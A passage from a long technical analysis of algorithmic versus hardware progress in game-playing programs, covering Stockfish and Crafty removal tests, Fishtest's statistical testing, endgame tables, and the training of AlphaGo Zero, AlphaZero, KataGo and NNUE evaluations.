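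Erdil and Besiroglu found the same dependence in image recognition, where researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a given accuracy falls. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%, more than ten times as fast. An old method can reach an easy target with more compute alone, so better algorithms appear to add little there.

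In the Stockfish project's tests, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play evenly when Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game, and about 16 times as long when Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds. The 16-fold figure is partly an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 still led at eightfold, the largest time handicap in the published results.

The table converts the gains into the time software took to double the value of a given amount of compute. Hardware that follows Moore's law takes about 24 months per doubling.

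| Engines | Years | Compute-equivalent gain | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at 1995 championship strength | 1995–2016 | 50 | 45 |
| Shredder 6 and Komodo 8, at 10 plies | 2002–2014 | 80 | 23 |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish of April 2020 | 2005–2020 | over 1,100 | under 18 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, fast games | 2013–2021 | 32 | 19 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 10-second games | 2021–2024 | 6 | 15 |
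| Stockfish 14 and 17, 60-second games | 2021–2024 | 16 | 10 |

The first row shows by far the slowest software improvement, and it is the only one in which the new engine plays at the level the old engine reached on its original machine. In the Fruit match, the old engine had far more compute than its programmer had planned for. These differences in test conditions probably explain much of the gap, although software may also have improved faster after 2005, when Fruit's source code became public.

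### Which factor goes first

Even at a fixed level of play, the shares of the Elo gain credited to hardware and software depend on which changes first. Hippke's Stockfish test measured three of the four combinations of engine and machine needed to see this. The Stockfish project's tests allow a rough estimate of the fourth, Stockfish 13 on the newer machine. In 5-second games, 20% more time raised Stockfish 7's rating by about 38 points and Stockfish 13's by about 28. If Stockfish 13 likewise gained three quarters as much from the newer machine as Stockfish 3 did, it would gain 142 points. In the table, Stockfish 3 on the older machine is set to zero.

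| | 2013 machine | 2021 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 521 (estimate) |

If the hardware changes first, the new machine adds 189 points to Stockfish 3 and replacing Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 adds the other 332, so hardware gets 36% of the credit. If the software changes first, it adds 379 points and the new machine adds only 142, so hardware gets 27%. Each order accounts for all 521 points, and neither is more correct. In the earlier invented ratings, the new engine gained more from new hardware than the old one did, so whichever factor changed second got the extra credit. Here the new engine gained less than the old one, perhaps because of draws, so the factor that changes first gets more credit.

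Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values. Hardware gets (189 + 142)/2, or about 166 points, which is 32% of the total, and software gets (379 + 332)/2, or about 356 points. Adding data as a third factor would require averaging six orders and rating eight combinations instead of four. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley values for images using a fitted model to predict the combinations that nobody had built.

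This method gives the same share to two factors with identical effects, but its equal split of the overlap between hardware and software is a convention. Christiano's pair of matches keeps the overlap separate, which is better for a question about research effort.

Order and strength may also explain some of the disagreement about Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress: evidence from computer chess*, which compared engines at a fixed clock speed. Erdil and Besiroglu write in one place that Adamczewski found hardware to be about twice as important as software, and in another that hardware accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. The first would make hardware's share about 67%, close to Hyatt's result for Crafty. Both figures are higher than the one-third share found with the Stockfish versions, which would be expected if Adamczewski's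 comparison goes back to slower machines, where each doubling added more strength.

### Software written for its hardware

Some chess programmers doubt that software progress can be separated from hardware progress even in principle. Thorsten Czub's *The future of computer chess* (2025) proposed a strict test. If algorithms had really improved, a modern programmer should be able to beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer from the early 1990s, on the same hardware. The machine had an 8-bit processor running at 5 MHz, 64 kilobytes for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and the Swedish list rated it 1950. Czub suggested that anything that doesn't fit on this hardware may be hardware progress.

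Christopher Whittington, who wrote chess programs in the 8-bit era, made a similar case with better examples. Neural-network evaluations need a lot of memory, and so do the large tables Stockfish uses to record which moves have worked well during the search. Stockfish also gathers a lot of information about a position in its first milliseconds of searching, which a slow machine can't do. Whittington guessed that most of the progress had come from hardware that made new methods possible.

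Another contributor pointed out that this standard absurdly implies there has been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s had much better machines than Alan Turing had then. The Fruit match is also strong evidence against Whittington. A hand-written Stockfish from 2020 would run well in the 512 megabytes of a good 2005 PC, and it beat Fruit, a strong 2005 engine, with less than a thousandth of the time. Zhukov had given Stockfish only 8 megabytes for storing positions, and Fruit 256.

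In the Stockfish project's tests with games of 60 seconds, Stockfish 15.1 lost no measurable strength when its store of searched positions shrank from 64 megabytes to 16, but lost about 48 points when it shrank to 1. In games four times as long, it lost 95 points when the store shrank from 256 megabytes to 1. A modern engine on an early 1990s PC would therefore lose some strength from having less memory, but much less than the gap between the engines.

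Learned evaluations depend more on modern machines, though they can be made very small. In the same thread as Czub, Zhukov (2025) cited Minifish, whose neural network and program fit into 64 kilobytes, and ice4, which takes up 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3151. Both still run on modern processors. Zhukov also quoted a rough estimate for the 386, a 1980s processor. Stockfish 6 had run on one at about 1,000 nodes a second, and Stockfish 17.1 searches about 35% as many nodes in the same time. At 350 nodes a second, it should still play at a rating above 3000, but the machine doesn't have enough memory for the network.

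Faster computers also helped developers improve the engines before these matches. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing many thousands of fast games, which programmers in 1995 could not have done at that scale. Slowing Stockfish to the speed of a 486 reduces the compute it uses to play, but Stockfish keeps the improvements found through those tests.

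## Removing one part at a time: search rules, opening books and endgame tables

A match between an old engine and a new one measures the combined effect of hundreds of software changes. To measure one part's contribution, programmers remove it, play thousands of games, and see how far the rating falls. Bob Hyatt did this with the main search rules in Crafty, and the Stockfish project has done it with most of the rules in its search.

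### How engines avoid searching

Different move orders often lead to the same position. If White plays A, Black replies B and White continues with C, the board is usually the same as after C, B and A. A transposition table, also called a hash table, stores the positions the engine has searched, with the result, the search depth and the best move found for each. If a position comes up again and the earlier search was deep enough, the engine reuses the result. If the earlier search was too shallow, the engine can still try the stored move first.

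That first move matters because alpha-beta saves work only when the engine tries strong moves early. Most engines search to one ply, then two, then three, and each round fills the table with moves for the next round to try first. After the table's move, engines usually try captures that win material, then "killer" moves, which are quiet moves that refuted a neighbouring line. Many engines sort the remaining moves by how often each has worked elsewhere in the search. One hobby programmer gained about 50 Elo by switching to rules of this kind from ordering moves only by the engine's evaluation.

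Null-move pruning relies on the assumption that some legal move is always better than doing nothing. When one side seems so far ahead that its opponent would have avoided the position, the engine lets that side pass and searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual. If the side that passed is still far enough ahead, a real move would presumably do at least as well, so the engine drops the line. R is the number of plies cut from this search. If each ply multiplies the work by 6, the check takes about 1/36 as much work as a full-depth search when R = 2, and about 1/216 as much when R = 3.

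The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse. This happens mostly in endgames, so Stockfish doesn't try a null move when the side to move has only a king and pawns. A shallow search can also miss tactics. One compromise, according to *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010), is to use R = 3 high in the tree and R = 2 near the bottom, where less depth remains. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008), the program uses R = 3 and checks the null-move result by searching the position one ply less deeply than normal. This was tactically stronger than ordinary R = 2 pruning and produced a smaller tree, and the saving grew with depth.

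Late-move reductions, or LMR, depend on good move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves in a position to full depth and the later ones, which are probably worse, at least one ply shallower. If a later move turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again. This second search is traditionally at full depth, but Stockfish has done well by adjusting the depth based on the result of the reduced search, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*. Most engines exempt moves that are likely to matter. Crafty, for example, did not reduce the table move, killer moves, captures, checks, escapes from check or pushes of passed pawns.

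### Depth on a fixed budget

The effective branching factor measures the combined result of these rules. It is the number *b* for which a search of *d* plies takes b^d nodes. With a budget of *N* nodes, the engine therefore reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

In *Hardware vs Software*, the programmer Charles Roberson gave rough values of *b* for successive stages of computer chess. With 10 million nodes, they lead to these depths:

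| Stage | Effective branching factor | Depth in plies |
|---|---|---|
| Full search with no pruning | 40 | 4.4 |
| Alpha-beta | 6 | 9.0 |
| Early 1990s | 4 | 11.6 |
| 2008 | 2 | 23.3 |

Roberson used these numbers to argue that software had contributed more than hardware. A 20-ply search takes about a million times as many nodes at a branching factor of 4 (4^20) as at a factor of 2 (2^20), and hardware had not sped up that much since 1992.

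Stockfish's branching factor has kept falling. The project measured how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth in a single search from the starting position. With 10 million nodes, the versions complete these depths:

| Version | Deepest completed search |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 (2018) | 21 |
| Stockfish 11 (2020) | 23 |
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | 25 |
| Stockfish 15 (2022) | 25 |
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | 29 |
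| Stockfish 17 (2024) | 32 |

Stockfish 9 needs 306 million nodes to search to a depth of 32 plies and Stockfish 17 needs 9 million, so by this measure the newer search is equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

But depth is a poor measure of strength. Uri Blass replied to Roberson that the branching factor proves nothing, because a program that prunes more plays worse at the same depth. Stockfish 12 and 15 reach the same depth with 10 million nodes, yet Stockfish 15 was 174 to 222 points stronger in fast games, depending on the openings. The formula also ignores the captures that an engine plays out before it evaluates a position. *Dynamic Move Chains* (2014) estimates that in a five-ply search these could take 15 to 40 times as many nodes as the main search.

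Removal tests therefore have to account for time. Hyatt pointed out in the forum thread *LMR* that at a fixed depth of 12 plies, an engine plays better with null-move pruning switched off, because it examines more positions and the extra time isn't counted against it. Don, another programmer in that thread, tested at fixed depth but corrected each rating for the time the engine had used, so a version rated 2180 could come out ahead of one rated 2200 if it took half as long.

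### Taking parts out of Crafty

Hyatt tested Crafty 22.9 in four forms against a fixed group of other engines. Each form played two runs of 31,128 games, and the two runs never differed by more than 5 points. The table shows the average ratings from *Hardware vs Software*:

| | Without null move | With null move |
|---|---|---|
| Without LMR | 2516 | 2594 |
| With LMR | 2595 | 2637 |

The full engine loses 121 points when both rules are removed. It loses a little over 40 when either one is removed alone, so the separate losses add up to only about 85. The stripped engine gains nearly 80 points when either rule is added alone, so the separate gains add up to almost 160. The Shapley average gives each rule about 60 points.

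Both rules save work by searching unpromising lines less deeply, so once one has shortened a line, the other can save less. Hyatt called the two ideas complementary, but that usually means each is worth more when the other is present. Michael Sherwin, who wrote the engine RomiChess, also doubted that they were complementary, because applying both reductions to the same line may make the search too shallow and lose some of the benefit.

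At Hyatt's roughly 75 points per doubling of speed, the 121 points equal about 1.6 doublings, or a threefold speedup, far less than Roberson's factor of a million. Shallower searches miss things, and the games were very fast, so the reductions had less depth in which to compound.

Hyatt also compared the 120 points with the gain from hardware. Crafty searched about 75,000 positions a second in 1996 and about 10 million in 2008. That is a factor of about 133 (Hyatt gave about 24), or seven doublings, which would be worth about 500 points at 75 points each. Even if the later doublings were worth less, hardware added far more than null move and LMR.

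Those two rules are only part of the software. In Hyatt's later matches, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version on the same machine. Null move can't account for much of that gain, because Hyatt had already used it in the 1989 world championship. Most of the rest must have come from evaluation, tuning and smaller search changes.

In *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt defined a software improvement as a new idea that significantly improves play, such as killer moves or endgame databases. He excluded tuning, meaning changes to the numbers in an existing evaluation. Matthew Hull agreed, comparing a better combination of known elements to a better setting of the dials on a synthesizer. Another contributor answered that this creates three categories: hardware, new techniques and all other software work. Hardware clearly beats new techniques alone, but it might not beat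 the other two combined. Much of the disagreement between Hyatt and the other programmers was about which category tuning belonged in.

Simplifying the evaluation caused the largest drop. Crafty lost 389 rating points when Hyatt reduced its evaluation to a count of material, with a bishop or knight worth 3.25 and a queen 9.7. Roberson's engine Telepath lost about 500 in a smaller test of the same kind. Blass had expected a loss of around 1,000. H. G. Muller explained that an engine could recover much of the loss with a few simple terms, such as a small bonus for pieces near the centre and a large one for advanced pawns.

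Much of Crafty's chess knowledge was old, however. Hyatt had programmed evaluation terms for pawn races in the 1970s. A removal test shows how much a part is worth in today's engine, but not when programmers found the idea.

### The same rule in other engines

Hyatt reported in the forum thread *value of LMR and null-move* that Stockfish 1.8 lost 44 rating points when he switched off LMR, based on about 20,000 games per version against a mixed group of opponents. In a second run, with about 2,800 games per version, it lost 60. Ed Schröder played the two versions against each other at a longer time limit, and the one with LMR won by 37 wins to 7, with 56 draws. This is a lead of 108 rating points, but with only 100 games it could be anything from 65 to 155.

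A contributor to the thread put the value of LMR in the newest Crafty at nearly 200 points. Hyatt had measured 80 the year before, and pointed out that the newer version reduced moves and pruned more aggressively, but did not know how the two changes added up. (Another contributor gave 200 as the value of LMR and null move together, so the larger figure may include both.)

The figure for Stockfish is also low because its other rules already skipped some of the late moves that LMR would have reduced. With five plies left to search, it skipped nearly all quiet moves after the eleventh. LMR would look more valuable in an engine that skipped fewer moves.

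The value of these rules can also grow with time. Milos Stanisavljevic removed both null move and LMR from the engine Ippo and played it against the full version. The results that Stanisavljevic posted were:

| Time limit per game | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 130 |
| 15 seconds, plus 0.25 per move | 146 |
| 1 minute, plus 1 second per move | 200 |
| 4 minutes, plus 4 seconds per move | 242 |

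The last match had only 500 games at the time, while the others had 2,000 each. Matches between two versions of one engine exaggerate the gap, as Hyatt objected, but they do so in every row, so this probably doesn't explain the increase. A lower branching factor saves more work the deeper the search goes, so the gain should be larger in longer games.

Removing a rule can also make it look more valuable than it is. One contributor noted that an engine without LMR has a larger branching factor, so its time management needs retuning. Testers seldom retune it, so the engine plays with settings its programmers chose for the complete version.

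### Stockfish's price list

Stockfish's source code has Elo estimates next to many of its search rules. Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele explains in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) that the developers made the first set by disabling each feature in turn and playing 60,000 fast games, which gave a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo points. They wanted to find out which features were good targets for improvement or simplification.

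In the table, early futility pruning means dropping a line when the evaluation already favours one side so strongly that searching further is unlikely to change the verdict. Singular extensions mean searching a move an extra ply or two deeper when it looks much better than all the alternatives.

| Rule | 2018 | 2020 | Later version with learned evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early futility pruning | 30 | 50 | 25 |
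| Pruning of moves at shallow depth | 170 | 200 | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 60 | | 58 |
| Late-move reductions | | | 98 |
| Null-move pruning | | | 22 |

The code for early futility pruning was the same in 2018 and 2020 apart from its margins. VandeVondele (2020), *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, attributes the rise in its value from 30 to 50 to changes elsewhere in the search. Its value also depended strongly on the time limit, while the value of singular extensions hardly did.

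The later version of the code also includes estimates for the separate rules that make up shallow-depth pruning. Removing them one at a time lowers playing strength by about 7, 0, 9, 2, 9 and 3 points, a total of 30, but removing the whole group lowers it by 98. When one rule is missing, the others still discard most of the same moves, so removing any single rule has little effect even though the group is one of the most valuable parts of the search.

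The small figures are also unreliable. FauziAkram (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820*, estimated the missing values from 25,000 games each. The error with that many games is nearly 3 points, so a rule marked as worth 1 may be worth nothing. FauziAkram also rounded results to the nearest non-negative whole number, so a rule that slightly hurt the engine in testing appears as 0.

### How Fishtest accepts or rejects a change

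Stockfish's developers run these tests on Fishtest, a public system in which volunteers' computers play the games. They also use it to decide which changes go into the engine. Most changes are tested first with a short time limit, and those that pass are tested again with a longer one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* prescribes the same two stages for new neural networks.

Each stage is a sequential probability ratio test. The developer specifies two hypotheses, for example that the change gains 0 points or that it gains 2. As the games come in, Fishtest calculates how much better the second hypothesis explains the results:

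$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{results if the gain is 2})}{P(\text{results if the gain is 0})}$$

The change passes when this number reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), which gives a 5% chance of error in each direction. The number of games is not fixed in advance, so a very good or very bad change needs few games.

Next Chess Move's *VVLTC search tune* records a set of new search parameters that passed after 26,136 games, with 6,564 wins, 6,305 losses and 13,267 draws, a gain of about 3.4 points by the Elo formula. Another set, by Muzhen Gaming (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240121-1149*, gained about 1.2 points and needed 117,338 games. A test can stay undecided for long if the true gain lies between the two hypotheses. Blass, in *SPRT questions*, describes a test whose hypotheses were 0 and 4.5. After 233,707 games the change was ahead by about 1.3 points,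 and the test's ratio was 0.72, well short of either limit.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest gets more information from each game by counting games in pairs, because an advantage for White largely cancels out within a pair. In the test with 117,338 games, counting the games separately gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and counting them in pairs gives about 0.9. Without pairing, the test would need more than twice as many games to get the smaller margin. Fishtest also expresses the two hypotheses in normalised Elo, so the length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the openings.

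The settings suit small changes. When Larry Kaufman used them for a match between Komodo at 8 plies and Komodo at 7, the test stopped only after 149 wins, 94 draws and 30 losses, a lead of about 160 Elo points. An ordinary significance test would have detected the difference much earlier. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that a tester who expects gains of 60 or 70 points should choose different hypotheses.

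A worthless change has a 1 in 20 chance of passing one test stage by luck and about a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. After five attempts, the chance that at least one has passed both stages is about 1.2%, compared with 23% for a single stage. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* sets a limit of four or five tries per idea. It also warns that the estimated gains of accepted changes add up to more than the engine's measured improvement, because changes that were lucky in their tests are more likely to pass, while unlucky ones tend to be rejected and left out of the sum. To measure progress, the faq recommends separate matches against a fixed older release.

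Those matches measure the combined effect of many small gains. Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than its predecessor after "hundreds of improvements to the codebase", according to Stockfish's release notes. If 200 of them affected play, the average gain was a quarter of a point. A removal test would need about 1.6 million games to measure a gain that small, even with a margin of error as large as the gain. The same notes give Fishtest's peak rate as 25,600 games a minute, so it could play that many in about an hour, but few other testers could.

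On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 144 points at the short time limit between version 14 in July 2021 and version 18 in January 2026. None of the eight releases over that period added more than 39 points. Stockfish 12, which introduced learned evaluation, made an unusually large gain of 168 points.

The Stockfish project reports maximum gains. Its notes for version 16 give a gain of up to 50 points over version 15, while the index shows 54 at its short limit and only 2 at its long one. For version 16.1, the notes give up to 27 points, and the index shows between −2 and 9. As with the older versions, the gaps between versions shrink in longer games.

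### What tree search changed in Go

Go programs took a large step forward in 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Good rules for judging a Go position had proved very hard to write, and the older programs were weak. Some beat a 6 dan trainee in the Ing Cup challenge with a 13-stone handicap, which puts their strength at about 8 kyu.

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced the new search and won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. MoGo, from a French team, soon followed. In August 2008 MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan on the full 19×19 board with nine handicap stones. If a professional is two or three ranks above a 6 dan amateur, MoGo played at about 1 or 2 kyu. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with four stones, which by the same estimate put it at 4 or 5 dan.

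These are single games, and hardware accounts for part of the gain. MoGo used 800 processors against Kim, or 9.6 doublings from one processor. At the MoGo ladder's rate of roughly one rank per doubling, it might have been several ranks weaker on one processor. But the search method also contributed, because older programs probably could not have gained nearly as much from 800 processors. A deeper search helps little when the evaluation at the end is poor, while Monte Carlo tree search uses extra compute to simulate more games and get better averages.

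### Endgame tables

Hippke, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, wrote that seven-piece endgame tables "seem to be worth about 50 ELO", without describing a test. The Stockfish project has measured the effect of six-piece tables, and its figures are much lower. The tests used games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and the testers kept the tables in working memory so that slow disks would not cost any time. Each figure has an error of about 1.5 points:

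| Stockfish version | Elo gained from six-piece tables |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 16.5 |
| 11 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 11.1 |
| 14 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

The value of endgame tables was steady for years, then fell by half with Stockfish 12, the first version with a learned evaluation. This was probably because the new evaluation already handled most simple endgames correctly. In Stockfish 15, the tables helped about as much as a 1.3% speedup would.

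Another test compared table sizes in a 2018 version of Stockfish. Four-piece tables gained nothing, adding the five-piece tables gained 9 points, and adding the six-piece tables gained 11 more. Seven-piece tables would have had to add another 30 points to reach Hippke's figure of 50, more than all the smaller tables together. In longer games, six-piece tables gained about 11 points. Hippke's figure looks too high for any recent Stockfish, though an engine with weak endgame play could gain more.

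### Opening books and memory

There is no comparable measurement for opening books. Hippke called their influence small and suspected that it had shrunk as engines improved. When Roberson suggested testing Crafty without its book, Hyatt answered in *Hardware vs Software* that Crafty never used one in these tests. Its games began from about 4,000 set positions, and it played each position from both sides.

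Most testers now exclude books in this way. For example, the SCCT (2021) list started games from a shared set of openings with colours switched, and gave every engine 128 megabytes of hash memory and four-piece endgame tables. The Swedish list left the books in, so its ratings don't show whether an engine gained from a better book or a better search.

Hippke estimated the effect of memory for transposition tables at only a few Elo, which holds as long as the table is large enough. In the Stockfish project's tests with 60-second games, the loss depended on how full the table became:

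| Table size in megabytes | Average share filled | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11% | 0 |
| 16 | 34% | none measurable |
| 8 | 51% | 11 |
| 4 | 69% | 22 |
| 2 | 83% | 30 |
| 1 | 90% | 48 |

The project advises keeping the table less than about 30% full. Faster machines and longer games fill it sooner, so memory has to grow with compute for the loss to stay small. These tests show the loss from a small table. Removing the table altogether would probably weaken the engine more, because the engine would also lose the stored moves it tries first.

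### Stored knowledge as past compute

Hippke called endgame tables a trade-off between space and compute, and the same is true of transposition tables. Both let the engine look up a result instead of calculating it again. The main difference is that the engine calculated the transposition table entries itself seconds earlier, while someone else's machine calculated the endgame tables years earlier. Endgame tables are therefore data on the engine's disk, but they belong with compute in an analysis of what limits progress.

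Opening books have more mixed origins. A book compiled from grandmaster games depends on human play, whereas one compiled from engine analysis is stored search. A single value for "data" would combine the two, so a tester would need to know how the programmers made the book. Christiano's approach leaves out stored results that a team of the period could not have afforded to compute, so it avoids having to classify a book as data or search.

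### Parts that made other parts possible

The result of a removal test also depends on the speed of the computer, as the history of null-move pruning shows. The programmers of the Soviet program Kaissa described a "blank move" in 1975, and Hyatt used a depth reduction of R = 1 in 1989. In 1995 he tried R = 2 at depths of 4 or 5 plies and found that the program played badly. He explained in *Hardware vs Software* that a null move three plies into a five-ply search leaves so little depth that the program misses forks and mate threats. The rule became useful when machines could search deeper. A removal test on a modern computer measures the rule's full value today, but the same rule would have lowered the rating on a slow enough machine.

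LMR may have depended on hardware in a similar way. Tord Romstad, who wrote the engine Glaurung, recalled that programmers had largely abandoned LMR years before it became popular, and that most of the few who tried it again on Romstad's advice reported no success. Sherwin guessed that slow machines were the reason, because shallow searches with reductions miss tactics. Blass disagreed and thought LMR finds simple tactics faster in most cases. Nobody in the discussion tested LMR on an old machine, which could have settled the question.

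Removal tests also understate a part's value when programmers built other parts on top of it. If a tester deletes null-move pruning, the engine keeps the features that greater depth made worthwhile. In the early 1990s, according to the programmer of Diep, some programmers argued against a richer evaluation because it might slow the search by two plies, and being outsearched by even one ply often lost the game. By 2008 two plies mattered much less, so programmers could use evaluations with more chess knowledge. Crafty's 389 points for evaluation therefore depend partly on the pruning rules and faster machines that made the extra depth easier to reach, and no test that removes one part from the finished engine can measure how much.

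## Training experiments on learned evaluation and self-play data

When Bob Hyatt removed parts of his chess program Crafty to test their value, the most valuable was the evaluation, which he had written by hand. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, evaluation rules for Go proved too hard to write, so programs had to learn their knowledge, first from databases of games and later from self-play. The strongest engines in both games now use a learned evaluation.

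The neural network behind a learned evaluation is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Programmers train it on positions that come with a target, such as the result of the game. After each batch of positions, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to move the output closer to the targets. Programmers still choose the form of the network and the targets, but they no longer set the values of features such as doubled pawns by hand.

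A match with equal thinking time does not account for training compute, so everything an engine gained from training appears in the result as better software.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo had two networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, which let the tree search focus on promising moves, and the value network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winners of games that the policy network had played against itself. The human data came from thousands of amateur and professional games (DeepMind, 2017).

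AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a single network with random weights, which produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of the result. For every move of self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations of tree search and recorded the share that went through each legal move. These shares usually favour better moves than the network's own probabilities do, because the search has examined the replies. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the search's shares, and the improved network then made the next searches stronger. The quantity that training reduces is

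$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the result and *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error (*z* − *v*)² is 0.8² = 0.64. The sum over moves is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* match the search's shares π, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The only outside information used in training is the rules of Go, which determine the legal moves and the winner.

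The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match between them by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament at five seconds a move:

| Program | Human games in training | Playing hardware | Rating |
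|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | no | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | | 3055 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee can't have come from more playing hardware, since it used a twelfth as many TPUs.

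DeepMind tested how much the network's design contributed by training four networks on the same set of self-play games, so the differences in strength came from the design. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the output of the block before, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600, partly because one network takes less time to run than two. But the games came from AlphaGo Zero after 72 hours of training. The older design might never have produced games that good, so it could have fallen further behind if each design had trained on its own games.

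Switching off the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. At the speed of the training games, five seconds per move allowed about 20,000 simulations, so the search added roughly 150 points per doubling of simulations. The network alone, at 3055, was within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 GPUs and a full search. However, the network's training relied on search, because every move it learned from had taken 1,600 simulations. Removing the search from the finished program therefore removes only the compute used in play, not the compute used in training.

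### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to 41 TPU chips running for a year. The same calculation gives about five TPU-years for the nine-hour chess run.

In chess, AlphaZero passed the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. It won 28 games of their match and drew 72, a lead of 100 Elo points. The conditions probably made the gap look larger than it was. Stockfish had 64 threads and a minute per move, so at 70 million positions a second it would have examined about 4 billion positions per move. Its transposition table had only 1 gigabyte, enough for perhaps 100 million. In the Stockfish project's own tests, an overfull table lowered playing strength by up to 48 Elo points. Even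 so, a program with no chess knowledge beyond the rules had at least matched an evaluation that people had refined for decades.

The rules of Go apply the same way when the board is rotated or reflected, so DeepMind turned each of AlphaGo Zero's positions into eight training examples. This required no more games and hardly any more computing. AlphaZero didn't use this method because chess lacks these symmetries, but it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

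### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu developed to reduce the compute needed for self-play training. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, and beat it by 239 games to 161 when both used 1,600 simulations a move. In image recognition, the training compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy took seven years to fall by a similar factor. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell faster in Go.

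Wu tested the main changes by removing them one at a time in shorter runs of about two days:

| Change removed | Elo lost | Extra training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who ends up owning each point, and the final score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling, which gives every part of the network information about the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, such as marking stones that a standard tactic would capture | 161 | 1.55 times |
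| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the wasted simulations from the training target | 53 | 1.25 times |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, with the two changes that depend on Go contributing a factor of 2.6 and the four general ones a factor of 3.6. That leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu thinks the tests understate the benefit of the changes, because several were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it during the run, so the early games took less computation. None of the removal tests covered this.

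Most of these changes get more information from the same amount of computing. AlphaZero trains its value estimate on a single result per game. If a player lost because of a misjudgement in one corner, that result doesn't show which corner, but the ownership target does because it records the final owner of every point on the board.

KataGo varied the amount of search from move to move. At first, it searched a random quarter of its moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 100, an average of 225. The same compute therefore produced 600/225, or 2.7 times, as many games as it would have with 600 simulations for every move. Only the moves searched with 600 simulations served as training examples, so the number of examples per unit of compute fell by a third. Wu accepted this because each game provides many moves but only one result.

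Despite the saving in compute, KataGo's developers trained its later networks for over 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 41 GPU-years, roughly 30 times as much as the first run.

### A neural network on an ordinary processor

Stockfish's search depends on evaluating millions of positions a second, and a network like AlphaZero's would slow it down far too much. In 2018 Yu Nasu published a solution for shogi, the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. It relies on the fact that a single move changes very little on the board.

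The input to such a network is a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a white knight on f3, and only a few dozen of them are true in any position. The first layer is a set of running totals, and each true fact adds its own weights to them. With 1,000 totals and 30 pieces on the board, calculating the totals from scratch takes 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 additions. But when the knight moves from f3 to e5, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the engine subtracts one set of weights and adds another, which takes only 2,000 operations. A few small layers then turn the totals into an evaluation.

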